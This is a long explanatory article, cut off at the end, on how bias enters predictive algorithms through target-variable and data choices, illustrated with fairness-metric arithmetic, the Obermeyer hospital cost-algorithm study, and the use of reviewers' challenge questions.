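# How bias enters algorithm design and which challenge questions reduce it

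## What is algorithmic bias, and what is a challenge question?

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically disadvantages a group of people in a way that its purpose does not justify. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use systems that predict something about a person and then act on the prediction, so when errors fall more heavily on one group, its members can be denied loans or jobs, or lose their liberty. The bias is often unintentional. Designers decide what a system should predict, which records it should learn from, what counts as a good result and how to test it, and any of these decisions can work against one group. A challenge question is a prepared question that prompts designers to justify, test or reconsider one specific decision. Advocates hope these questions will help designers find problems they would otherwise have missed.

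### A model that scores job applicants

Most of these systems use supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from past cases with known outcomes and then applies it to new cases. For example, a company that receives thousands of applications a year for call-centre jobs might want help deciding whom to interview. It first chooses the features, which are the facts about each applicant that the rule may use, such as years of experience, qualifications and typing-test results. It then chooses the target variable, which is the recorded outcome that the rule should predict. The company wants to know who will be good at the job, but its files don't record that. They do record whether each employee's manager gave a good rating after the first year, so the designers use that rating as a proxy, or stand-in, for job performance. The features and ratings of past employees make up the training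 data.

During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the rule to make one number, the objective, as small or as large as possible. Here the objective might be the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, with a good rating counting as 1 and any other rating as 0. The finished rule is the model, and it gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) treats this score as an estimate of the probability of the outcome given the person's features. The company then sets a threshold, say 0.6, and invites everyone who scores at or above it to an interview. The invitation or rejection is the decision. Moving the threshold to 0.5 changes who gets an interview without changing the model.

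Designers normally hold some data back. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes dividing the data into three portions. Designers use the first to build the model and the second to choose between versions. They leave the third untouched until the end, so that the result on it approximates the model's performance on people whose data was not used to develop it.

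Mitchell and colleagues point to earlier choices, including which actions are open to the decision-maker. If the company can only invite or reject applicants, a fairness measure can show whether rejections fall evenly on men and women, but not whether it was sensible to reject someone for a slow typing test when a week's practice would have fixed the problem.

### Three senses of the word "bias"

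Mitchell and colleagues call "biased" a "now overloaded word", and it does have several meanings. Statisticians use "bias" for an error that leans in one direction instead of cancelling out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is statistically biased, but it isn't unfair to anyone in particular. Psychologists use the word for cognitive bias, a systematic error in human judgement, such as the habit of looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes. "Algorithmic bias" uses the social sense, which concerns who loses out and whether the loss is justified. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) draw similar distinctions in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They divide bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and criticise most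 remedies for addressing only the statistical kind.

Data can be biased in one sense but not another. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of income records that are accurate and representative, and so free of statistical bias, in a society that systematically pays women less. A lender who relies on those records may perpetuate the disadvantage. One kind of bias can also cause another. Heavier policing of one community produces more arrests there, so anyone who uses arrests to measure crime gets a statistical error with a social cause. Cognitive bias comes from the designers, who may accept managers' ratings as the truth about performance simply because those are the numbers they have.

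American courts further divide bias in the social sense into disparate treatment and disparate impact, according to Schwartz and colleagues. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision disfavours someone because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group. An algorithm can cause disparate impact even when its designers take great care to avoid disparate treatment.

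Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) gave an early and lasting definition, which calls a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A random glitch that loses one applicant an interview is not bias, and neither is a systematic error with no unfair result. The paper divides bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society and its institutions, as when managers rate women lower for the same work and a hiring model reproduces the pattern. Technical bias comes from the limits or workings of the technology. If a typing test does not work with a screen reader, blind applicants will do badly on it however well they type. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, because the users or their circumstances have changed. For example, a company might open an office abroad,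 where applicants hold qualifications that are not in the training data.

Questions asked at the design stage can uncover pre-existing and technical bias, because both are already present. Emergent bias has not yet appeared at that stage, so a question can at best prompt the team to plan for it.

Later authors have classified the sources of bias differently. Suresh and Guttag distinguish six, and the legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe distinguishes three according to the law that applies to each. Eboigbe's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), places a discriminatory rule that someone wrote into the code under disparate treatment law, and a pattern absorbed from historically skewed data under disparate impact law. A design choice that nobody tested before release falls under a duty to investigate, which Eboigbe considers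 still underdeveloped. Challenge questions are most relevant to this third source, since asking them is one way to investigate.

### Why "is it fair?" has no single answer

To check its model, the company would need four quantities, computed separately for each group of applicants. The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model would invite. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suited applicants whom it would reject. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuited applicants whom it would invite. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of invited applicants who turn out to be suited. A fifth quantity, the base rate *p*, is the share of the group that is suited, and it describes the applicants rather than the model.

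Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 applicants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Suited and invited | 400 | 240 |
| Suited and rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuited and invited | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuited and rejected | 400 | 640 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |
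| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

Two of these measures are the same for both groups. In each group, an invited applicant has an 80% chance of being suited, and a suited applicant has a 20% risk of rejection. But an unsuited applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B. Group B's selection rate is also three-fifths of group A's. US guidelines on employee selection, which Schwartz and colleagues quote, treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

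More careful engineering would not remove the mismatch. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities obey an identity:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

We can derive the false positive rate by counting. In a group of *n* people, *np* are suited, and the model invites *np*(1 − FNR) of them. If a fraction PPV (the precision) of all invitees is suited, the number of unsuited invitees is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number of suited ones. Dividing this number by the *n*(1 − *p*) unsuited people in the group gives the false positive rate. When PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The remaining factor, *p*/(1 − *p*), is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so their false positive rates are 20% and 8.6%.

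The company also cannot fix one row of the table without changing others. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its precision at 80%, the model would have to invite 187% of the group's suited applicants, which is impossible. If it let precision fall, it could equalise both error rates by inviting 140 unsuited people from group B alongside the 240 suited ones. But then only 63% of group B's invitees would be suited, and recruiters may learn to trust invitations to that group less. If the model instead invited 500 people from group B to equalise selection rates, at least 200 of them would be unsuited, because the group has only 300 suited applicants.

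Chouldechova worked this out in response to a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe answered that its high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova confirmed both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and with base rates that far apart, the tool could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates. If precision and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, the identity gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

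In court, a false positive harms the person being judged, because it can mean detention or a longer sentence for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. In the hiring example, it benefits the applicant. The same arithmetic therefore hurts the group with the higher base rate in court and favours it in hiring, and no formula can settle which measure should take priority. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on whose position one takes. Error rates suit the people being judged, who want to be treated like others with the same outcome, while precision suits the decision-maker, who knows only the prediction when deciding.

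The conflict also arises with risk scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets three conditions: a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of the outcome in every group, people with the outcome should have the same average score in every group, and people without it should also have the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the result applies equally to a panel of human judges.

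*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result by proving that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. It traces the argument back to disputes over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. A finite list checks only finitely many averages, so if the groups' data differ at all while passing every check, some other average must differ. However, the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a violation of some criterion, including differences that nobody would call unfair. The paper also shows that adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining gap.

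There are ways around the conflict, but each has a drawback. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that when base rates differ, a company can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it in effect picks at random. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people's conduct is fixed. If people respond to the rule, a designer can choose one that makes both precision and error rates equal across groups. This may be realistic where people can change the behaviour that the model predicts, but it helps little elsewhere.

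So a team must choose a measure and defend the choice. The base rates also depend on an earlier choice, because the table counts people as "suited" if a manager gave them a good rating.

### Where challenge questions come from

The phrase "challenge questions" has a history in management. *Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011), a Harvard Business Review article, gives executives twelve questions for reviewing a proposal from their staff. The first three are "preliminary questions" that the executive considers privately, such as whether the team has fallen in love with its own idea. The last three are "evaluation questions" about the proposal's forecasts and risks. Only the middle six are called "challenge questions", and they come with the instruction "Ask the recommenders". They cover whether a memorable success has influenced the diagnosis, whether the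 team considered credible alternatives, what information it would want if it had to decide again in a year, where the numbers came from, whether the team is relying on admiration for a person or company instead of evidence, and whether it is too attached to past decisions.

Each question targets a named cognitive bias and comes with an action to take. If the numbers look suspiciously close to an earlier figure, for instance, the executive asks for a new estimate made by a different method. Kahneman and colleagues wanted someone else to ask the questions because, in their view, people almost never catch their own intuitive errors, and knowing about cognitive biases does little to help. People can, however, spot such errors in others. The executive should therefore be completely independent of the team and should ask the questions before the decision, while it is still possible to reject the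 plan. If the company has already begun to carry out the plan, the executive has probably signalled a preference and in effect joined the team. Kahneman and colleagues reserve the exercise for decisions that are both important and recurring.

The article's evidence for the twelve questions is thin. It cites a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 business investments, in which organisations that worked to reduce cognitive bias in their decisions earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. The study did not test the twelve questions, and better-run companies may be more likely both to work on reducing bias and to earn higher returns. The article's other evidence is a story about three executives who used the questions and avoided trouble.

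In algorithm design, the reviewer still uses challenge questions to test the designers' reasoning, but the aim is to prevent harm to applicants rather than financial loss to the company. "Where did the numbers come from?" becomes "Who gave the ratings that the model learns from, and would two managers rate the same employee alike?" Questions written to catch cognitive bias may miss social bias, because a team could reason correctly about profit and still build a model that disadvantages a group.

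Challenge questions have several relatives, which differ mainly in who asks whom and when.

| Term | What it is | Who asks whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge question | A prepared question about one specific choice | A reviewer asks the designers, or designers ask one another | While the team can still change the choice |
| Checklist | A fixed list of questions or actions | The organisation asks the team, which usually answers for itself | At set points in the project |
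| Datasheet | A document of standard questions and answers about a dataset | Future users, through the standard questions, ask the dataset's creators | When the creators assemble or release the data |
| Audit | A measurement of how a finished system treats different groups | An examiner, inside or outside the organisation, tests the system | After the team has built it, often after release |
| Red team | People with orders to make a system fail or to find harms its designers missed | The red team attacks the system and reports to its owners | Usually before release, sometimes in use |

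In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data, covering among other things why someone collected it, what it contains and what uses its creators recommend. Red teams cost more than questions, so businesses use them selectively. In McKinsey's *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track*, Tim Koller suggests a red team for a big acquisition and, when less is at stake, a single devil's advocate who brings tough questions.

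Audits and challenge questions can each easily miss what the other finds. An audit may show that the company's model invites 30% of one group and 50% of another without showing which choice caused the gap. A question about managers' ratings addresses a likely cause, but the answer doesn't show how large the effect is.

### Noticing, changing, and a measured fall in bias

Researchers have often evaluated tools like challenge questions without establishing whether they work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of playbooks, toolkits, documentation templates and similar tools, and found that most focused on usability and sidelined the effect on how people build AI. Usability doesn't show that a tool works, because a designer can find a checklist clear and pleasant to use without changing the model.

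A challenge question can have three distinct outcomes. The least demanding is noticing, in which a designer names a problem after hearing the question, such as managers rating women lower for equal work. To tell whether the question helped, we also need to know how many designers would have named the problem without it. Unprompted recognition is when a designer names a problem before anyone asks about problems of that kind.

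The second outcome is a change to the system, such as a new target variable, more data or a different threshold, which may or may not help. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she adds many more pictures of women, and its performance on women improves. Her colleague has a model that learns from human ratings of job candidates and seldom predicts that women are suitable. He copies her remedy and collects far more records of women, but the model behaves exactly as before and the women who apply are no better off, because the fault is in the ratings and the new records have the same kind of ratings.

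Only the third outcome, a measured fall in bias, concerns those women directly, and whether bias has fallen depends on the measure used. A team that equalises false positive rates may be lowering precision for one group, so a reported improvement means most when the team named its measure in advance and also published the others. Even several measures can mislead if they all draw on the same records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring example from Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled data so that the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured against data from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

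## How does the choice of what to predict create bias?

The call-centre company chose managers' ratings to stand in for job performance, but it could have used calls handled per hour, or whether the person was still in the job a year later. Each choice would have produced a different model and a different list of people to interview. Teams easily overlook this decision because they make it early and then build and test the model on the assumption that it was right.

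*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes three ways in which a target variable can work against a group. First, fewer members of the group may have the quality an employer wants. The employer may have a good reason for wanting it, or may have missed another target that would serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people. Second, the available features may predict the outcome less well for some groups, which leads to more errors for their members. Third, the records may measure the outcome less accurately for some groups, as arrest records do with crime. This third problem is label-choice bias, in which the target variable departs from the quantity of real interest by different amounts in different groups.

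A target can also serve an objectionable goal, and measuring it more accurately would not fix that. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote a calculation in which a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one needy student's tuition and splits it among four wealthier students. The four pay the rest of their fees, and the university earns an extra $240,000 over four years.

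### Perfect predictions of the wrong thing

Suppose a health system wants to give extra nursing care to its sickest patients. It has no direct record of how sick people are, so it predicts what each patient will cost next year and offers the care to anyone predicted to cost 5,000 or more. Patients in group A cost 1,000 per illness, while patients in group B cost 700, perhaps because they live further from a clinic and miss appointments. The model predicts everyone's cost exactly.

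| Illnesses | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,800 | Neither |
| 5 | 5,000 | 3,500 | A only |
| 6 | 6,000 | 4,200 | A only |
| 7 | 7,000 | 4,900 | A only |
| 8 | 8,000 | 5,600 | Both |

A patient in group A qualifies with five illnesses, while a patient in group B needs eight. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would still find no error in either group.

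To put this generally, let *H* be a person's true need, *Y* the proxy and *S* the model's score, all in the same units, and let *D* = *Y* − *H* be the gap between proxy and need. Suppose the score is right about the proxy on average in every group *g*, so that people with score *s* have an average *Y* of *s*. Then their average need is

$$E[H \mid S=s, g] = s - E[D \mid S=s, g]$$

Two groups with the same score therefore have the same average need only if they have the same average gap. In the example, we can express need as what a patient's illnesses would cost at group A's rate. A patient in group A with a score of 7,000 has seven illnesses and a gap of zero. A patient in group B with the same score has ten illnesses, a need of 10,000 and a gap of −3,000. The gaps differ by 3,000, which is what the three extra illnesses would cost at group A's rate.

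A gap is much less of a problem when it is the same in both groups. If every illness cost 700 for everybody, the health system could lower its threshold to 3,500, and every patient with five illnesses would qualify.

Improving a model's predictions can make label-choice bias worse. Suppose the model at first uses only the number of illnesses each patient has, and the two groups are equally large at every number of illnesses. Its best prediction is the average cost, 850 per illness, so patients in both groups qualify with six illnesses. The designers then add each patient's clinic, which reveals the group. The cost predictions become perfect, but patients in group A again need five illnesses to qualify and patients in group B need eight. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this effect and reports that extra features can worsen predictions of the true outcome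 when the label is biased.

Adding more records of the same kind did not help the women in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, and it can do harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which even fairly weak bias in a disadvantaged group's labels could make it better to leave that group out of the training data.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

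The invented example simplifies a real one. Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to identify candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial model's output, but this team also had the model's inputs and objective, and the patients' later health records.

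The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

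The software predicted cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars and white patients 4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were 35,541 and 34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

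The two findings are consistent because the hospital's Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including problems with transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and lower trust in medicine, but do not work out how much each contributes.

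A simple comparison of average spending would have hidden all this. Black patients cost more overall, 8,442 dollars against 7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.9 active illnesses on average against 1.2. Dividing cost by illnesses gives roughly 4,400 dollars per illness for Black patients and 6,300 for white patients, which is the 7-to-10 ratio of the invented example. (The division is crude, since not all medical spending goes on chronic illness.)

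To see how the disparity affected places on the programme, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until both groups were equally healthy at the margin. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation compares patients on the illnesses they turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of how unequal the patients' health was than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

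To test what a better model might achieve, the researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
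|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for noticeably less of total spending, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending. Avoidable spending matters because, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, care management works mainly by preventing emergencies. It raises some other costs, such as primary care. A hospital that wanted to save money would have given up little by predicting illness instead of cost.

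Doctors did not correct much of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Selecting randomly among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. If the hospital had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of score, 26.9% would have been Black.

### The repair and what came after it

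After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it using its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. With the same sample, features and training process, this change reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions.

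That is a fall of 84%, as the paper reports. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, gives 86%, but the paper's counts don't support that figure. The percentage is the fall in bias, measured as excess illness at equal scores, in an experimental version of the product run on historical records. It doesn't mean that 84% more Black patients received help or that anyone's health improved.

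The study didn't name the company, but journalists and officials soon identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to either show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. Two US senators also wrote to federal agencies and five large health companies, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

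Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", saying hospitals use much more than cost to select patients. Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) quotes UnitedHealth's statement that the most important element was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. It also quotes Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, who noted that the study covered a single medical centre and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in its use. The company's own replication largely settles whether the scores were biased elsewhere, but it doesn't show how other hospitals used them, so Burghard's question remains partly open. At the hospital in the study, doctors had the final say for most candidates, but their decisions barely changed the racial mix.

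In December 2019, Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* (2019) described the company as working to fix the product. Obermeyer and colleagues had called the new index a first step and hoped to include improvements in a future release. It is unclear whether the repaired version ever replaced the original in hospitals. More than four years later, Wyden (2024) still cited the case at a Senate hearing as a glaring example of racial bias in medical AI.

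The study influenced how others test such tools. Milliman (2020), a company that sells competing risk scores, tested its own models for racial bias, starting from the study's comparison of health at equal scores, though as a vendor it has an interest in the result. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets early. The method identified the least biased of the three targets in the table above from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

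Older ways of testing for bias are still used alongside these checks. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, which models patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, tests for bias by comparing predicted with actual cost in each racial group. This is a sensible check if the user cares about cost, but it is inadequate if the user wants to find the sickest patients, because Optum's software would have passed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity review would also have approved cost, because it is well measured and reliably tracks the use of care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, also consider bias from the choice of what to predict harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

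### How teams settle on a target

Optum's choice to predict cost was conventional. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries review that judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and academics built similar tools. To learn how a team chooses what to predict, someone has to observe the team while it decides.

Passi and Barocas studied a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017, while one of them worked there as a data scientist. They followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. The project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

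The business team first agreed that a good lead was someone who brought the dealer business, which meant someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different lending rules, so the task became to predict which dealer would accept which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had accepted, so the team turned to credit scores, which lenders rely on heavily. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because the law barred it from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. Suppliers also used different, overlapping ranges. The business analysts then said that, according to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan. The team therefore simplified the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

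So a credit score was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether a person could get a loan, which was a proxy for quality. The project still failed because too many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, where the models did little better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team would have had to buy paid data to find out whether it would. Two months later the company halted the work.

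The two main versions of the target would have treated borrowers very differently. Matching people to dealers would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but it would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. The cut-off at 500 would have hidden everyone below it, even from dealers who had lent to such people before, but it might also have introduced dealers to customers they had previously ignored. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of its system, and that the cost and availability of data shaped the target far more than anyone's values did. Because CarCorp never launched the model, the study can't show that anybody lost a loan, but it documents a series of reasonable practical decisions in which nobody had an obvious occasion to ask who would lose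 out.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation more widely. They interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about past projects and gave them an exercise in choosing a target for a vague idea such as "academically at risk". Most of the interviewees practised "bricolage", which means making do with whatever is to hand. They started from the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and adjusted it.

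The interviewees weighed five considerations when choosing what to predict: validity (whether the target measures what the team means to measure), how well a model could predict the target, how simple it was to explain and maintain, how easily it would transfer to another school or hospital, and how much money and effort it would require. They often compromised on validity. One interviewee, who worked on diabetes, switched from predicting heart problems, which proved difficult, to predicting kidney problems, which the available blood markers tracked closely. The markers were so closely related to the definition of kidney disease that the good result meant less than it seemed to. The interviewee accepted this because the project was a demonstration of a method, but would have worried more in a clinic. Another interviewee replaced a composite measure of student engagement with a single outcome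 because engineers and product managers distrusted the composite when it contradicted their views.

The data scientists held some standards more firmly than others. One would not proceed with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Validity has no comparable score, and interviewees relaxed that standard when the stakes seemed low or the alternative was expensive. Medical cost is simple and predictable, and every insurer already records it, so collecting it adds no expense. A team applying these standards could therefore choose it over a measure of illness without anyone arguing that it was the better measure of need.

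Careful validation can still miss a difference between groups. One interviewee measured students' "academic work ethic" by how far their grades were above or below what their test scores predicted. In support of the measure, students with low scores on it were more willing to copy homework, and the scores matched who stayed on and graduated. Yet a student who works evenings to pay the rent may also have lower grades than her test scores predict, so she would get a low work-ethic score. Checking the measure against students as a whole wouldn't reveal this, and checking it against graduation might make the problem worse, since the same job could stop her from finishing.

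Guerdan and colleagues reviewed the available toolkits for designers, including those for fairness and documentation, and found that they generally begin after the team has chosen its target. They knew of only two systems designed specifically to help people construct one. They suggest setting a minimum standard for each of the five considerations at the start, so that repeated revisions don't gradually reduce validity, but they have not tested this idea. They don't recommend forcing teams to settle the target before seeing any data, because interviewees made some of their best discoveries while experimenting. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and described their work from memory, so the study is better evidence of how teams choose targets than of how often the result is biased.

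### When the target is what people click

Many online services learn from what their users click, watch or buy. Economists call preferences inferred from such behaviour "revealed preferences". In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) contrast these with "normative preferences", what people would want on reflection, and argue that designers wrongly treat the two as the same. People act out of habit or haste, and they choose immediate rewards over what they would prefer on reflection. Netflix users, for instance, fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream something else. In an experiment the article cites, researchers paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, the participants used it 22% less than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

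A recommender that mistakes habit for preference becomes biased when the gap between people's quick and considered choices is larger for some groups than for others. Otherwise, it may serve everyone badly without being biased against any group. Morewedge and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook that found this kind of bias. An algorithm trained on the posts that users viewed showed more bias against people outside the user's own group than one trained on whom users had added as friends, which takes more thought. Both targets recorded real behaviour, and a designer could have defended either as a measure of what users want.

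The article is a short commentary that reports no new experiment, and most of its examples concern users' welfare, not unfair treatment of groups. Its proposed remedies are still relevant to the choice of target. Designers could observe behaviour over longer periods, give more weight to deliberate choices, or combine behaviour with surveys. Morewedge and colleagues advise against relying on surveys alone, because people often can't explain their preferences.

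### Why designers still need proxies

Proxies are often unavoidable. Hospitals don't record "need" directly, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's decision to predict cost reasonable, since one purpose of the programme was to save money. Collecting better data can also burden the people it is supposed to help. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a mathematics tutoring platform, had few proper test scores but didn't want more testing because it would take time from pupils' lessons.

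A measure that sounds closer to the truth may also be biased. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses a national US health survey to compare two measures of diabetes, a doctor's diagnosis and a blood test. The blood test reveals cases that were never diagnosed, which can happen when people rarely see a doctor. A model trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk for every racial group, and the error was especially large for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model had race as a feature. The repaired hospital algorithm may have a milder version of this problem, because its index relies partly on chronic conditions, which enter the records only after someone diagnoses them.

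A closer measure may also be noisier, but noise in a target is usually easier to deal with than a difference between groups. Suppose a nurse visits each patient and estimates the number of illnesses, typically missing by three in either direction but getting it right on average in both groups. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so for 100 similar patients it is 3/√100, or 0.3 illnesses. But a 30% shortfall in group B's recorded costs stays at 30% however many patients the hospital adds. The noisy measure is still a poor choice for a group with very few records to average over, and nurses' visits cost far more than insurance claims.

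The hospital can instead visit only a sample of patients to obtain the better measure, then compare the groups at equal scores. This test later became central to the Algorithmic Bias Playbook, a guide for organisations that use such tools. Guerdan and colleagues found two data scientists already using a similar check, though not to look for bias. The data scientists trained models on a plentiful, easily collected outcome and checked them against a scarce but trusted one.

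Sometimes the better prediction target comes from the people being assessed. Slides published by the National Academies describe a racial gap in knee pain that remained even among patients whose X-rays doctors had graded as equally severe, which seemed to suggest a cause outside the knee. Researchers then trained a model on the same kind of X-rays to predict patients' own reports of pain instead of the doctors' grades. The model's assessments accounted for much of the gap, so the X-rays had contained signs of the pain that the standard grades left out.

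## How do the data create bias?

A model with a sensible target variable can still be biased by the records it learns from. Those records may leave some people out, reflect a manager's prejudice, or exist only because of an earlier decision about whom to hire or where to look. In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions that AI engineers produced.

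People often call all of this "biased data". In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, the 2021 revision of their paper, Suresh and Guttag argue that the phrase makes data seem like a finished object and hides the human choices behind it. They identify seven sources of harm in the life of a system, adding learning bias to their original six. The table applies each one to the call-centre company.

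| Source | How it arises | Call-centre example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data describe an unequal world | Fewer women have led a team, because past employers promoted fewer of them |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few cases of some kind | Nearly all past employees were under 40 |
| Measurement bias | A feature or target variable is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, or a worse one for some groups | Managers rate women lower for equal work |
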